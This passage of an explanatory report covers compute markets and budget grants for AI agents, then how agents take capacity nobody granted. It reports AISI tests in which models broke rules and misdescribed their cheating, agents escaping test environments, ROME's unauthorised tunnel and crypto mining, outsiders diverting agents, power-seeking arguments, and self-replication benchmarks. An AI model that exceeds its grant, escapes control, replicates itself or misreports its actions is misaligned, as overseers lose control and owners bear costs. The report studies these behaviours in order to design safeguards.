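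|---|---|---|---|
| Inference auction | 1,542 | 60% | 319 s |
| Groups together, bids ignored | 1,376 | 59% | 322 s |
| Highest bid first | 1,936 | 23% | 615 s |
| Order of arrival | 1,322 | 21% | 629 s |

*Means of three trials. Total value is in the same units as the bids.*

The auction produced 12% more value than the order that ignored bids, without slowing the server. Serving the highest bids first produced 26% more value than the auction but took almost twice as long. The 26% figure overstates the advantage, because the measure of value counts a call's place in the order but not its actual wait.

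When calls shared documents of several thousand tokens, the average wait for the first token was 46 seconds with the auction and 559 seconds when the highest bid was served first. But when all the calls fitted in the cache, keeping groups together saved no time and reduced the value by 20%. When only one group placed bids, the auction produced up to twice as much value as scheduling that ignored the bids.

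Small batches leave little to reorder, and the gain in the main test fell from 12% to 1% with batches of 32. Large batches are practical only when the service is busy. When one call arrived per second, raising the batch size from 64 to 512 lengthened the average wait by more than four and a half minutes.

The researchers also simulated 60 batches in which half the users ran the bidding agent and tried to spend half of what honest bidding would cost. Total value averaged 91% of the best achievable on one workload and 93% on another. Value is lost because users who scale down their bids by different amounts can end up in the wrong order.

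No real users or AI agents chose bids in any of these tests. The assumption that value rises steadily with each place also fits deadlines poorly, because a call that arrives a minute late may be worth nothing.

### What the price should cover

An hourly price is the same however heavily the renter uses the GPU. In *Agora*, McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026) found that language-model workloads on the same hardware differed by up to 45 times in their use of individual resources. They propose a fixed charge of 25% of the usual hourly price, plus charges for arithmetic, memory traffic and traffic between GPUs. The total can't exceed 150% of the usual price. Using more of a resource never lowers the bill, so an agent can't save money by creating pointless work.

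The fixed charge would stop an agent from holding a GPU for almost nothing, but idle GPUs would still cost much less than they do now. In the earlier example, keeping eight idle GPUs for two hours cost $64, while releasing them carried an expected loss of $20. Under this pricing, keeping them would cost about $16, so the agent would have a reason to keep them.

Sellers can have an incentive to use more computing capacity than is efficient. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. It charges 25% above cost, and its user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The cheaper answer creates more value after costs, $1.15 compared with $0.80. But the provider makes four times as much profit from the expensive one, and the user will accept it because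 the only rival's offer is worse.

In their experiments, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that the current market was up to 19% inefficient. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the payment depends on how much better the winning offer is than the second-best. During a shortage, discouraging unnecessary computation would also leave more capacity for other users.

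### Where bids and needs part ways

Even honest bids measure only what each principal is willing to pay, which depends on budget as well as need. A $4 bid for a server might come from a student whose degree depends on the result, while a competing $10 bid is for a company's routine job.

An organisation can reduce this problem by giving principals credits that they can't buy with cash. If the student and a well-funded colleague receive equal credits, their bids differ mainly because they need the machines at different times. Someone still has to decide how many credits each principal gets, but only once a month instead of for every job.

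Credits weaken the case for honest bidding, though, because the proofs depend on unspent money keeping its value. If credits expire at midnight, an agent has no reason to save them and will bid everything it has left. Letting credits carry over gives it a reason to save, but a principal could then save for months and take the whole cluster for a night, so a limit on savings is a reasonable compromise.

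An agent can manipulate even a VCG auction by bidding under several identities. Suppose a company's job needs two servers and is worth $10, while another agent's job also needs both but is worth only $5. The agent loses if it bids honestly. If it registers twice and bids $10 for one server under each name, it wins with a total of $20. If either identity were removed, the remaining bidders could get at most $10 of value, which is what the agent's other identity already appears to get. Each identity therefore appears to cause the other bidders no loss, so the auction charges it nothing and the agent gets both servers free.

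The simpler auction, in which every principal wants one server, does not have this weakness. If jobs need several machines, the seller has to verify who is bidding.

Agents can also cooperate to keep prices down. If the $4 agent stays out of the original auction, both winners pay nothing. They save $8 between them, so they could pay the $4 agent to stay away. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) notes in its survey of auction methods that VCG auctions can be vulnerable to collusion. Harris and colleagues leave the problem to future work. Spawn let users label bidders as friendly so that their own subtasks would not raise the price. Two rivals could have abused that feature by labelling each other friendly.

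Agents built on the same model may bid alike without agreeing to. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) studied auctions in which agents buy the right to continue a task, not computing time. They argue that identical agents would bid the same amount, so the winner would pay the full value and gain nothing. With only one eligible buyer, the price collapses. Markets of agents with different costs and abilities avoided both extremes.

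In a market for computing time, identical bids would not show whose job should run first. That doesn't matter if the jobs are equally urgent. If they aren't, each principal should tell its agent how much a delay would matter, so that the bids don't depend on the model's estimate. Waldspurger and colleagues warned that programs may be less diverse than people and make decisions much faster, which could make prices less stable.

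A large buyer may bid for capacity partly to keep it from competitors. Honest bidding doesn't prevent this, because an honest bid includes what the buyer gains by delaying a rival. The seller can cap each principal's share, set a minimum price for periods when a buyer has no competition, and keep some machines out of the auction.

The laboratory could combine these rules by auctioning half of its night-time servers for credits and dividing the rest by fair share among principals. The researcher's agent could then spend several weeks' credits on her deadline, while users with no credits left could still run jobs. Neither Harris and colleagues nor Waldspurger and colleagues tested this combination, so the laboratory would need to try it on a few servers before relying on it.

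## Setting an agent's authority, budget and time limits

A cluster's sharing rules determine how much capacity the researcher gets, but she still has to decide how much of it her agent may use while she sleeps. The centre that runs the cluster may restrict her choice. Some centres want a person to approve every job, while others let agents submit jobs and hold the user responsible for the outcome.

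### What six computing centres allow

The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy is the strictest of the six compared here. An agent needs the user's explicit approval before it runs a system command or submits a job. The university also bans unattended agents, subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its task), and workflows in which an agent repeats and revises its own work. It argues that agents can take actions the researcher never intended, flood the system with jobs and delete data. Their behaviour is also hard to reconstruct after an incident because it can differ from run to run.

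Researchers at Purdue University already use agents, so its computing centre, RCAC, tries to make the agents' work more accurate. *Agentic AI at RCAC* calls this approach "proactive engagement, not prohibition". The centre provides files describing its clusters, settings for five harnesses and servers that agents can query for local information, all still prototypes. These should prevent mistakes such as writing a script for a scheduler that Purdue doesn't run. Under RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, users answer for everything their agents do, as if they had typed the commands themselves. Every job needs an explicit time limit, in case an agent starts one and loses track of it.

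The other four centres' conditions fall between these two. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, wants agents to take over repetitive work while people remain in control of correctness, performance and security. *AI Agents on HPC*, from Aalto University in Finland, encourages responsible use but warns that habits that are harmless on a laptop can destabilise a cluster. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* bans assistants from the login machines. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the first draft of CHTC's guide raises concerns about repeated queries and about background programs that keep running after the user has finished.

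| Centre | Submitting jobs | Where the agent may run | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Only with the user's approval | No heavy work on login machines | No unattended use and no subagents |
| Purdue | Allowed, with a time limit on each job | Login machines, for light work | User confirms destructive actions |
| NERSC | Allowed under the user's direction | Login machines, for small programs | Unrestricted access only inside an isolated environment |
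| Aalto | Agent should ask first | A separate login server | Ideally one agent, and 15 seconds between queue checks |
| Clemson | User checks the request first | Only on machines allocated through Slurm | No rapid loops of scheduler commands |
| Wisconsin | User reviews the command first | Submission machines, for light work | No long unattended runs |

### What the rules cost

Arizona's rule delays research most at night. Suppose an agent has ten half-hour experiments to run, each based on the previous result. If the gap between jobs were 16.3 minutes, the median for the Harvard agents, a series started at 10 p.m. would end around 5:30 a.m., provided no job had to queue. If the researcher had to approve each job and went to bed at 11, only two would run before morning. The rule would also have prohibited Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project.

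Approving every command is tiring as well as slow. At the Harvard agents' median pace, a user would have to approve about 212 commands an hour. NERSC warns of "approval fatigue", in which users see so many routine requests that they stop reading them. Requiring approval for every command can then give users little control over what the agent does.

Purdue's approach preserves the agent's speed, but the agent can delay other users' work until staff notice a problem. A time limit applies to each job and doesn't cap the number of jobs. An agent could submit 20 six-hour jobs with eight GPUs each and use 960 GPU-hours without exceeding any job's limit. Holding the user accountable afterwards doesn't undo the delay to others.

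Clemson's rule protects the login machines well, but the agent's session ends when its allocation does. The allocation in Clemson's example lasts two hours, so an agent started at 10 p.m. would stop at midnight, long before the researcher's job was due to start. A longer allocation would keep four processor cores occupied while the agent mostly waited.

Aalto's 15-second minimum still allows an agent to check the queue 1,440 times during a six-hour job, and a hundred agents could send 400 checks a minute. Moving agents to their own login server probably helps other users more, because an agent that crashes that server is less likely to lock them out. Wisconsin's ban on long unattended runs has much the same drawback as Arizona's, but agents at Wisconsin don't need approval for each harmless command if the user reviews the commands in batches.

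None of the six policies cites measurements of incidents prevented or research time lost, so they can't be ranked on results. They also depend heavily on users' cooperation, because a scheduler can enforce a time limit but can't verify that somebody read a job script before approving it. Arizona's caution makes sense for a centre that can't yet limit agents separately from their users. A centre that can cap an agent's jobs and GPU-hours could require approval only for the few requests that exceed those caps.

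### A $6,531 bill for a network scan

Outside a computing centre, the only limits on an agent may be those its principal sets. DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet. On 9 May 2026, an account describing itself as an AI agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the agent's request. The agent wrote that its user wanted it to register and get fully connected, and that its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories. Its deadline was the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The message included no spending limit.

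Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, summarises Lan Tian's account of what happened next. About a day later, the operator stopped the agent because of the cost, then emailed the DN42 mailing list to report an AWS bill of $6,531.30 and ask for cryptocurrency donations. The operator later said AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894.

Outsiders can't check these figures. Kelly found that readers must sign in to see the original request and that the email is missing from the public archive. The appeal for donations is another reason for caution, and one DN42 participant suspected a scam on the first day.

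The operator blamed repeated deployments of one CloudFormation template, a file from which AWS builds a set of machines and services. Each deployment duplicated the whole set. Some DN42 participants also tried to run up the bill. Tutorial of Life (2026) quotes Lan Tian, who described a "silent consensus" to waste the agent's tokens and its money on AWS. Participants asked it, for example, to calculate how long it would take to scan a block of 2¹²⁰ addresses. A spending limit therefore has to hold even when strangers persuade the agent to spend more.

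The original bill averages $272 an hour over 24 hours. The key's expiry date was far too late to help, since a week at that rate would cost about $46,000. A budget alert might also have come late. According to AWS documentation that Kelly cites, budget figures update at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. The agent could have spent $2,200 to $3,300 between updates. Nobody outside knows whether the operator had set an alert.

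A quota on running servers would have worked much faster, because AWS checks it when it receives a launch request. If the operator's explanation is right, a quota just large enough for one deployment would have blocked the second. The operator instead promised to restart with a restricted key and a scanning speed of at most 100 megabits a second. The key would prevent a repeat only if it couldn't launch extra servers, and the speed limit wouldn't limit how many were launched.

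### The terms of a grant

A grant is the set of permissions and limits that a principal gives an agent for a task. It should start with a separate identity, such as an account or key that only this agent uses. At NERSC, an agent has the same permissions as its user. If the agent had its own identity, the researcher could cut it off without locking herself out, and the logs would show which of them had acted. A centre could offer separate identities without adopting the wider proposal to treat agents as users in their own right.

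The agent must not be able to reach its principal's own credentials, or it could bypass the grant. Kelly similarly points out that a gateway, which checks an agent's requests before passing them on, can't stop a request that the agent sends directly to AWS with its own key. Many tools count only the cost of model calls, so they would have missed the cost of the servers in the DN42 case.

The grant should list the permitted hardware, the hours during which the agent may use it, and both a total and a daily spending cap. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a Codex agent that got stuck in a loop while its user was travelling. OpenAI kept charging him $5 for more credit, sometimes more than 20 times a day, until he had paid nearly $500. A total cap of $50 would have ended the loop after ten charges. A cap of $10 a day would have exposed the problem on the first day of repeated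 charges, but by itself it would still have allowed $300 in a month.

Software should check the total cap before each purchase, without waiting for the bill. When the agent orders a server, the software sets aside the most that the order could cost:

available = total cap − money spent − money set aside

If a new order could cost more than the available budget, the software refuses it. When the agent releases the server, the software records the actual cost and frees the rest of the reserved amount. It can calculate that cost from the agreed price and how long the agent held the server.

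Billing data are useful for checking this record, but they can be wrong, so they are a poor basis for drastic action. TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026) reports that a fault in July 2026 showed AWS customers absurd estimates, including $7.8 billion for someone whose previous bill was 43 cents. A program that deleted servers whenever the estimate passed a limit could have destroyed customers' work. Blocking new purchases and alerting the principal would be safer.

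Limits on simultaneous jobs catch duplicate orders early, but the grant should also cap total GPUs, because one job can request hundreds. Approval should depend on a commitment's price, how long it lasts and whether the principal can cancel it. A $30 server that the agent can stop at any time is less risky than a $30 monthly subscription that renews automatically. The principal can avoid approval fatigue by approving likely purchases in advance, within a price limit.

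### Passing a budget to subagents

Suppose an agent with $100 starts one subagent to prepare data and another to run trials. If the harness copies the parent's limit to both, the three agents can spend $300. The parent should instead transfer part of its budget to each subagent, as programs in the Spawn market did when they funded subtasks.

| Step | Spent | Set aside for subagents | Available to the parent |
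|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Parent gives the subagents $40 and $30 | $0 | $70 | $30 |
| First subagent spends $25 and ends | $25 | $30 | $45 |
| Second subagent spends $30 and ends | $55 | $0 | $45 |

The three columns always add up to $100. When the first subagent ends, the software moves the $25 that the subagent used from "set aside" to "spent" and returns the unused $15 to the parent. If the software also deducted the $25 from the parent's available money, it would count that amount twice and leave the parent with only $20.

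Subagents can also share one pool, but then the software has to check the balance and deduct the money in a single step. Otherwise, two subagents could both see $20 available, spend $15 each and overdraw the pool by $10.

The same accounting works for GPUs and hourly spending. A subagent's grant should end no later than its parent's, and a parent shouldn't be able to pass on a permission it doesn't have. NERSC recommends giving each subagent a narrow task and only the tools it needs. It adds that any program an agent starts should inherit the agent's restrictions, since the agent could otherwise escape them by launching another program.

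### Returning capacity after a crash

A crashed agent can't release its server. A lease solves this by expiring unless the holder renews it. For example, a lease might last 30 minutes, with the training program renewing it every ten. If the program crashes, the lease expires 20 to 30 minutes later, and a separate program shuts down the server. If the server costs $24 an hour, the wait costs $10 on average.

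A three-minute lease renewed every minute would cut that to about $1, but a two-minute fault in the renewal service could then shut down a healthy job. With the 30-minute lease, the job keeps running through any fault shorter than 20 minutes.

The training program should renew the lease because the language model may be inactive for hours while the job runs normally. The program should renew it only if training has advanced since the last renewal, so that a frozen job doesn't keep its GPUs.

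When a lease expires, two agents can end up working on the same task, which can also happen under RASER's three-minute inactivity rule. The first agent may only have lost its connection and may try to save results after a replacement has started. Numbering the leases prevents the two agents from overwriting each other's work. If the replacement has lease 8, the storage system rejects anything sent under lease 7.

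### When to save before losing capacity

If the agent knows when its capacity will end, it should start the last checkpoint early enough to finish saving it and copy it elsewhere. For a 35 GB checkpoint uploaded at SF Compute's speed, starting ten minutes before the end leaves a reasonable margin.

On a shared cluster there may be no warning at all. Purdue and Aalto both say that staff may stop disruptive agents without notice, and Aalto tells users to save often for that reason. The agent then has to save at regular intervals. If each save pauses training for *C* minutes, the agent saves every *t* minutes and failures come every *M* minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly:

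*C*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*)

The second term is *t* divided by 2*M* because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when *t* = √(2*CM*). If each save takes one minute and a failure comes every 20 hours, *t* is √(2 × 1 × 1,200), or about 49 minutes, and the job loses about 4% of its time.

A principal who only wants the GPUs back can give the agent a few minutes to save its work. If the agent is deleting files or attacking another system, she should cut off its access at once, even if unsaved work is lost.

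### One night's grant

The researcher could give her agent these terms at 10 p.m.:

| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
| Identity | A new key that can submit jobs and start or stop servers |
| Hardware | Eight GPUs, on the cluster or on one rented H100 server |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 9 a.m. |
| Total spending | $150, including model calls |
| Rate of spending | $30 an hour |
| Running jobs | One |
| Subagents | None |
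| Approval | Required for anything the agent can't cancel or that lasts past 9 a.m. |
| Lease | 30 minutes, renewed every ten |

The agent queues the job on the cluster. The job hasn't started by 2:15 a.m., so the agent cancels it and finds an eight-GPU server at $3 per GPU-hour, or $24 an hour. The agent has already spent $2 on model calls, and six hours of rental could cost $144, so $4 of the $150 budget would remain. If the order times out and the agent repeats it, the software refuses the second server because the two together would cost $48 an hour, which exceeds the hourly spending limit.

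If nothing goes wrong, the 5.8 hours of training end shortly after 8 a.m. and cost about $139. If the program last renews its lease at 4:35 and freezes at 4:40, the server stops at 5:05, at a cost of $68. Without a lease, the frozen server would have run until 8:15 and used the full $144.

The job saves every 45 minutes, so the latest checkpoint is from 4:30 and contains 2.25 hours of training. The remaining 3.55 hours of training would end around 8:40, just in time, but would cost $85, and the agent has only $80 left. The software rejects the order while the researcher is asleep.

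The $150 cap was therefore enough for one successful run but not for a restart. The researcher could have added a $20 reserve for the agent to use only after a crash, and only if the job could still finish by 9 a.m. Without that reserve, the agent can spend its last $80 on another 3.3 hours of computing and deliver a model with about 96% of the planned training, if she has said that this is acceptable.

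### Logs that a supervisor should check

Someone still needs to review what an agent did, even when it has limits. In *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, Jacobs cites a Financial Times report that Amazon took five months to notice that one project had exceeded its budget by 860%. The $1.8 million total implies an original budget of about $188,000. If Amazon spent the money evenly over the five months, the project passed its budget after about 16 days, and a weekly check would have caught it within the month. Amazon told the newspaper that such cases were small and isolated.

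For an agent like the researcher's, a supervisor should check these records:

- **Spending:** Compare the software's own record with the seller's bill, and look for repeated small charges like Albergotti's.
- **Running machines:** Match every server and reservation to a job, and look for duplicates.
- **Scheduler activity:** Look for bursts of submissions, frequent cancellations and constant queue checks.
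- **Refusals and approvals:** Repeated attempts to exceed a limit may mean that the limit is too low or that the agent is stuck. If the principal approves long requests within a second or two, she probably isn't reading them.
- **Leases and checkpoints:** Look for repeated renewals with no new checkpoint between them.
- **Credentials:** Any action by the agent under the principal's own account means that the separate identity has failed.

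Purdue already logs the programs users run, hardware activity, disk use and the contents of job scripts. Those records can show that an account submitted 500 jobs, but not why an agent decided to submit them. The harness should also save the agent's instructions and tool calls, with times and job numbers, somewhere the agent can't edit them.

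## When agents take capacity nobody granted

Suppose the researcher checks the logs at 9 a.m. and finds that her agent ran two servers overnight, although its grant allowed only one. Her response should depend on why the agent ordered the second server. If it did so by mistake, a stricter quota will prevent a repeat. If a stranger's message led it to order the server, she also needs to find out what else the stranger got from the agent.

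### Four explanations for the same server

An agent that takes extra capacity may just be careless. The training runs that held three GPUs instead of one look like carelessness, and so does the DN42 bill if the operator's explanation is right. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 models on two routine jobs, balancing load and maintaining a service, and scored them partly on an "Overuse Rate". A high rate may only mean that a model predicted demand badly and started too many copies of a service, so it wouldn't show that the model was trying to gain capacity.

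An agent may also break a rule to finish its task, as agents on Harvard's cluster may have done when they ran production work on test partitions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for rule-breaking, running each 475 times, and all five broke a stated rule or otherwise exceeded what the task allowed. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the behaviour depends more on training than on ability. In one test that a setup error had made impossible, a model kept working on its task with capacity nobody had granted, running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

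In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports. Later that month, AISI found agents acting against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single cybersecurity test. AISI accepts that a nearly impossible task may push agents towards unusual solutions. It doesn't think this fully explains their behaviour, because some agents chose a harmful route despite having instructions for the intended solution.

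The third explanation is diversion by an outsider. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders can often get agents to spend GPUs, quotas and other resources on the outsiders' goals without obtaining the credentials.

Finally, the agent may take capacity for an objective of its own, which neither its principal nor an outsider gave it. An agent has such an objective, whether or not it is conscious, if it steers towards the same outcome in many different situations, even when doing so doesn't help with its task.

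| Explanation | Evidence for it | Change that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The extra capacity sits idle or does the assigned work, and the agent doesn't hide it | Show the agent its current holdings, or correct the setting it misread |
| Breaking a rule to finish | The agent had seen the rule, and the capacity went to the assigned task | Give it a permitted way to finish |
| Diversion by an outsider | The results or money go to someone else, and a message, file or web page asked for them | Remove that text |
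| An objective of its own | The behaviour recurs in unrelated tasks, or the agent keeps the capacity after its task ends | None of the changes above |

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. When AISI asked its five models about their cheating, they acknowledged it was wrong less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning before the cheating step. Others reasoned about whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway.

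A better test is to restore the agent's saved state in an isolated copy of the system and run the task again with one change, such as removing the stranger's message. One rerun isn't enough. If an agent misbehaves in 8% of runs, roughly the share AISI found in July, it takes about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. Showing that a change has made the behaviour less frequent takes more runs.

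### What ROME's developers found

The best-known case that may fit the fourth explanation is ROME, a coding agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training in 2025. *Let It Flow*, the team's paper (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money through large amounts of calculation.

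The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with system records and training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs from those episodes showed the model starting the actions that led to the traffic.

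In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel can let an outsider into a machine whose firewall blocks incoming connections. The team also observed the agent using GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which slowed the training and raised its cost. The task prompts included no request for tunnels or mining, and the tasks did not require either.

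Wang and colleagues were training ROME with reinforcement learning, which they infer can lead an agent to take hazardous, unauthorised actions spontaneously. They call the tunnel and the mining "instrumental side effects" of letting the model use tools during training.

### What remains unknown about ROME's motive

The matching timestamps and tool calls are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but they don't show why it acted. In their account of the incident, the developers don't say how much the agent mined, who would have received the money or what was at the outside address. They also quote none of the model's reasoning.

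Without those details, an outsider could still have been behind the diversion. Many of ROME's training tasks came from public GitHub repositories, and a file or software package in one of them could have contained instructions to mine. The agent's log would show the same tool calls either way. The developers ruled out the task prompts as the source, but they do not say whether they checked the files. They know about this route, because they later put malicious files and vulnerable software packages into practice tasks to teach the model to avoid such traps.

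Training can also reinforce mining even if the agent has no goal in doing it. ROME's developers started from a method called REINFORCE, which uses the score for a whole attempt to adjust the probability of every step in it. If an agent happens to start a mining program during an attempt that passes the tests, training makes the mining more likely along with the useful steps. The developers then built a method that gives credit to smaller groups of steps, but they do not say which method they were using when the incident happened.

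If the agent had kept mining in unrelated tasks even when mining lowered its score, or had tried to spend the money, that would be evidence of an objective, but the developers report neither.

Press coverage in March 2026 made the case sound more certain. The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests both an escape and concealment. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The developers' account of the incident contains no such reasoning. Nobody outside the team appears to have published an analysis of the logs, so the evidence shows only that unauthorised mining occurred, and the cause remains unknown.

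### The argument that most goals call for more resources

Oramas's interpretation fits an argument that is older than language models. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made it in 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises it as the claim that an agent with more resources can better achieve its ends, whatever they are. An agent calculating digits of π and one trying to cure a disease could both benefit from another server. Philosophers call acquiring resources an instrumentally convergent goal, because agents with very different final goals have a reason to pursue it.

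*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the argument some formal support. Money, energy and computing capacity make an agent more effective at any goal it sets itself, so acquiring them can count as gaining power. The paper makes a similar case for information, citing a theorem that free information never leaves an agent worse off on average if it maximises expected utility. The theorem may not extend to servers, which usually aren't free.

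In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power mathematically as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. They aimed to show that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is the better strategy for most possible goals.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agent has finished an experiment. If it releases its GPUs, only one outcome is possible, but if it keeps them, it can choose among three others, such as training for longer, running more tests or starting a new project. Each possible ranking of these four outcomes represents a goal the agent could have. An outcome that requires the GPUs comes first in three-quarters of the rankings, so three-quarters of these goals favour keeping the GPUs.

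### Replies from Gallow and Thorstad

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the argument supports less than its proponents claim. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that randomly chosen desires create only biases towards particular choices, not guarantees. He finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but he questions how strong these biases are and how much they depend on how one picks the random desires.

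In the GPU example, if keeping the GPUs allowed 11 outcomes and releasing them allowed ten others, only 11 in 21 arrangements, or 52%, would favour keeping them. The calculation also gives every arrangement equal weight, but developers train agents towards particular goals. If training makes an agent value the one outcome in which it releases its GPUs, the number of other possible goals doesn't matter.

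Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the argument tends to run together:

- **Goal realization:** Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

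The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an agent can have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the others for one of them. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim needs even more support, because most people who pursue some money or power don't pursue unlimited amounts.

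Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment he cites, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. An agent that trained with plenty of free GPUs might likewise learn to collect GPUs. But Thorstad argues that such mistakes come mostly from simple systems and fall far short of the third claim. He also argues that language models understand human values well. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research.

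AISI's cheating tests weaken this last point. A model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it, so a good answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how an agent will behave. Thorstad's distinction between something being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it still holds. He is also arguing mainly against claims of catastrophe, so his conclusion could be true even if agents regularly take a few GPUs they shouldn't.

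*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a conditional claim that researchers have to test on trained models. It uses six types of prompt based on the classic intermediate goals. Another model scores each response from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cutoff for counting it as convergent. The scores measure what a model writes, so researchers would need a different test to find out whether the model would take a server.

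### A bounded task with a priced budget

These arguments are about agents in general, so applying them to the researcher's agent takes some inference. Suppose finishing the job by 9 a.m. is worth $400 to her, and a server costs $144 for the night. Each server that runs the job has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others.

| Servers | Chance that the job finishes | Value added by the last server | Price of the last server |
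|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $360 | $144 |
| 2 | 99% | $36 | $144 |
| 3 | 99.9% | $3.60 | $144 |

Giving an agent a bounded task doesn't remove its reason to acquire more capacity. An agent that considers only whether the job finishes has a reason to rent a second server, a third and even a tenth, because each one slightly raises the chance of success, although the benefit shrinks quickly. If the agent also considers the price, it should rent only one.

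The price affects only capacity that the agent has to buy. If the agent can use a colleague's idle server for free, doing so adds $36 of value without reducing the budget. A priced budget can therefore make unapproved capacity more attractive than approved capacity. To prevent this, the researcher needs access controls and an instruction that a job completed on unapproved machines counts as a failure.

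Omohundro's reasoning implies that an agent concerned only with the job and its budget would refuse the $144 backup but use the colleague's server. The agent would also release everything once the job was done, since more capacity would no longer help. Keeping servers after that, with no later task to prepare for, would be a sign of some other objective.

Turner and colleagues' result is a count across possible goals, so it is of little use for predicting what an agent with a known goal will do. It becomes relevant if training has given the agent a goal that its developers don't know about. Gallow's analysis supports at most a tendency to keep options open, which might affect a close decision but probably wouldn't outweigh $144. On Thorstad's view, the agent might not take the colleague's server even if it would be useful, because the agent may also give weight to the rule against taking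 it. The only way to learn how much weight a particular model gives such rules is to test it.

### Whether models can obtain computing capacity

Researchers have studied agents' ability to acquire capacity mostly as part of self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. To do this without help, the agent needs a copy of its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a machine to run them on, and a way to keep the copy running.

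In April 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering these steps. The five leading models it tested could start machines at cloud companies but struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining computing capacity and money, and had more trouble copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access to them. AISI appears not to have published newer figures for these evaluations.

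Later tests by others suggest further progress on the copying step. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, reports that three open-weight models set up working copies of themselves on vulnerable test servers without human help, and that those copies could repeat the process. The success rate was 33% for Qwen3.6-27B and 19% for the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Among closed models, the rate was 33% for GPT-5.4, compared with 6% for the older Opus 4 and 0% for the older GPT-5.

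Some replication tests don't measure whether a model can obtain computing capacity. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the researchers supplied the capacity and treated obtaining it as a separate ability, so their results don't show whether the models could have found or paid for a machine.

A model that is able to replicate may not be inclined to do so. AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring inclination. An automated process regularly shuts down parts of a service to reclaim capacity, and the researchers check whether the agent managing the service copies itself in response. An agent on a cluster that allows preemption would face similar pressure in ordinary work.

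### How tests differ from real conditions

AISI considers models unlikely to replicate outside controlled tests. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require completing several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). An agent that could try 20 times would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, but each failure would give a cloud company or an administrator another chance to notice it.

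Acquiring capacity can be easier in practice than in the tests. An agent that already holds its principal's cloud key doesn't need to open an account or pass an identity check, and some sellers, such as Hyperbolic, let agents pay for GPUs directly. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program, by the paper's account the first of its kind, that rents commercial servers with Bitcoin and copies itself onto them. Its developers built it to do this, so it shows that software can make such purchases but not that a language model would choose to.

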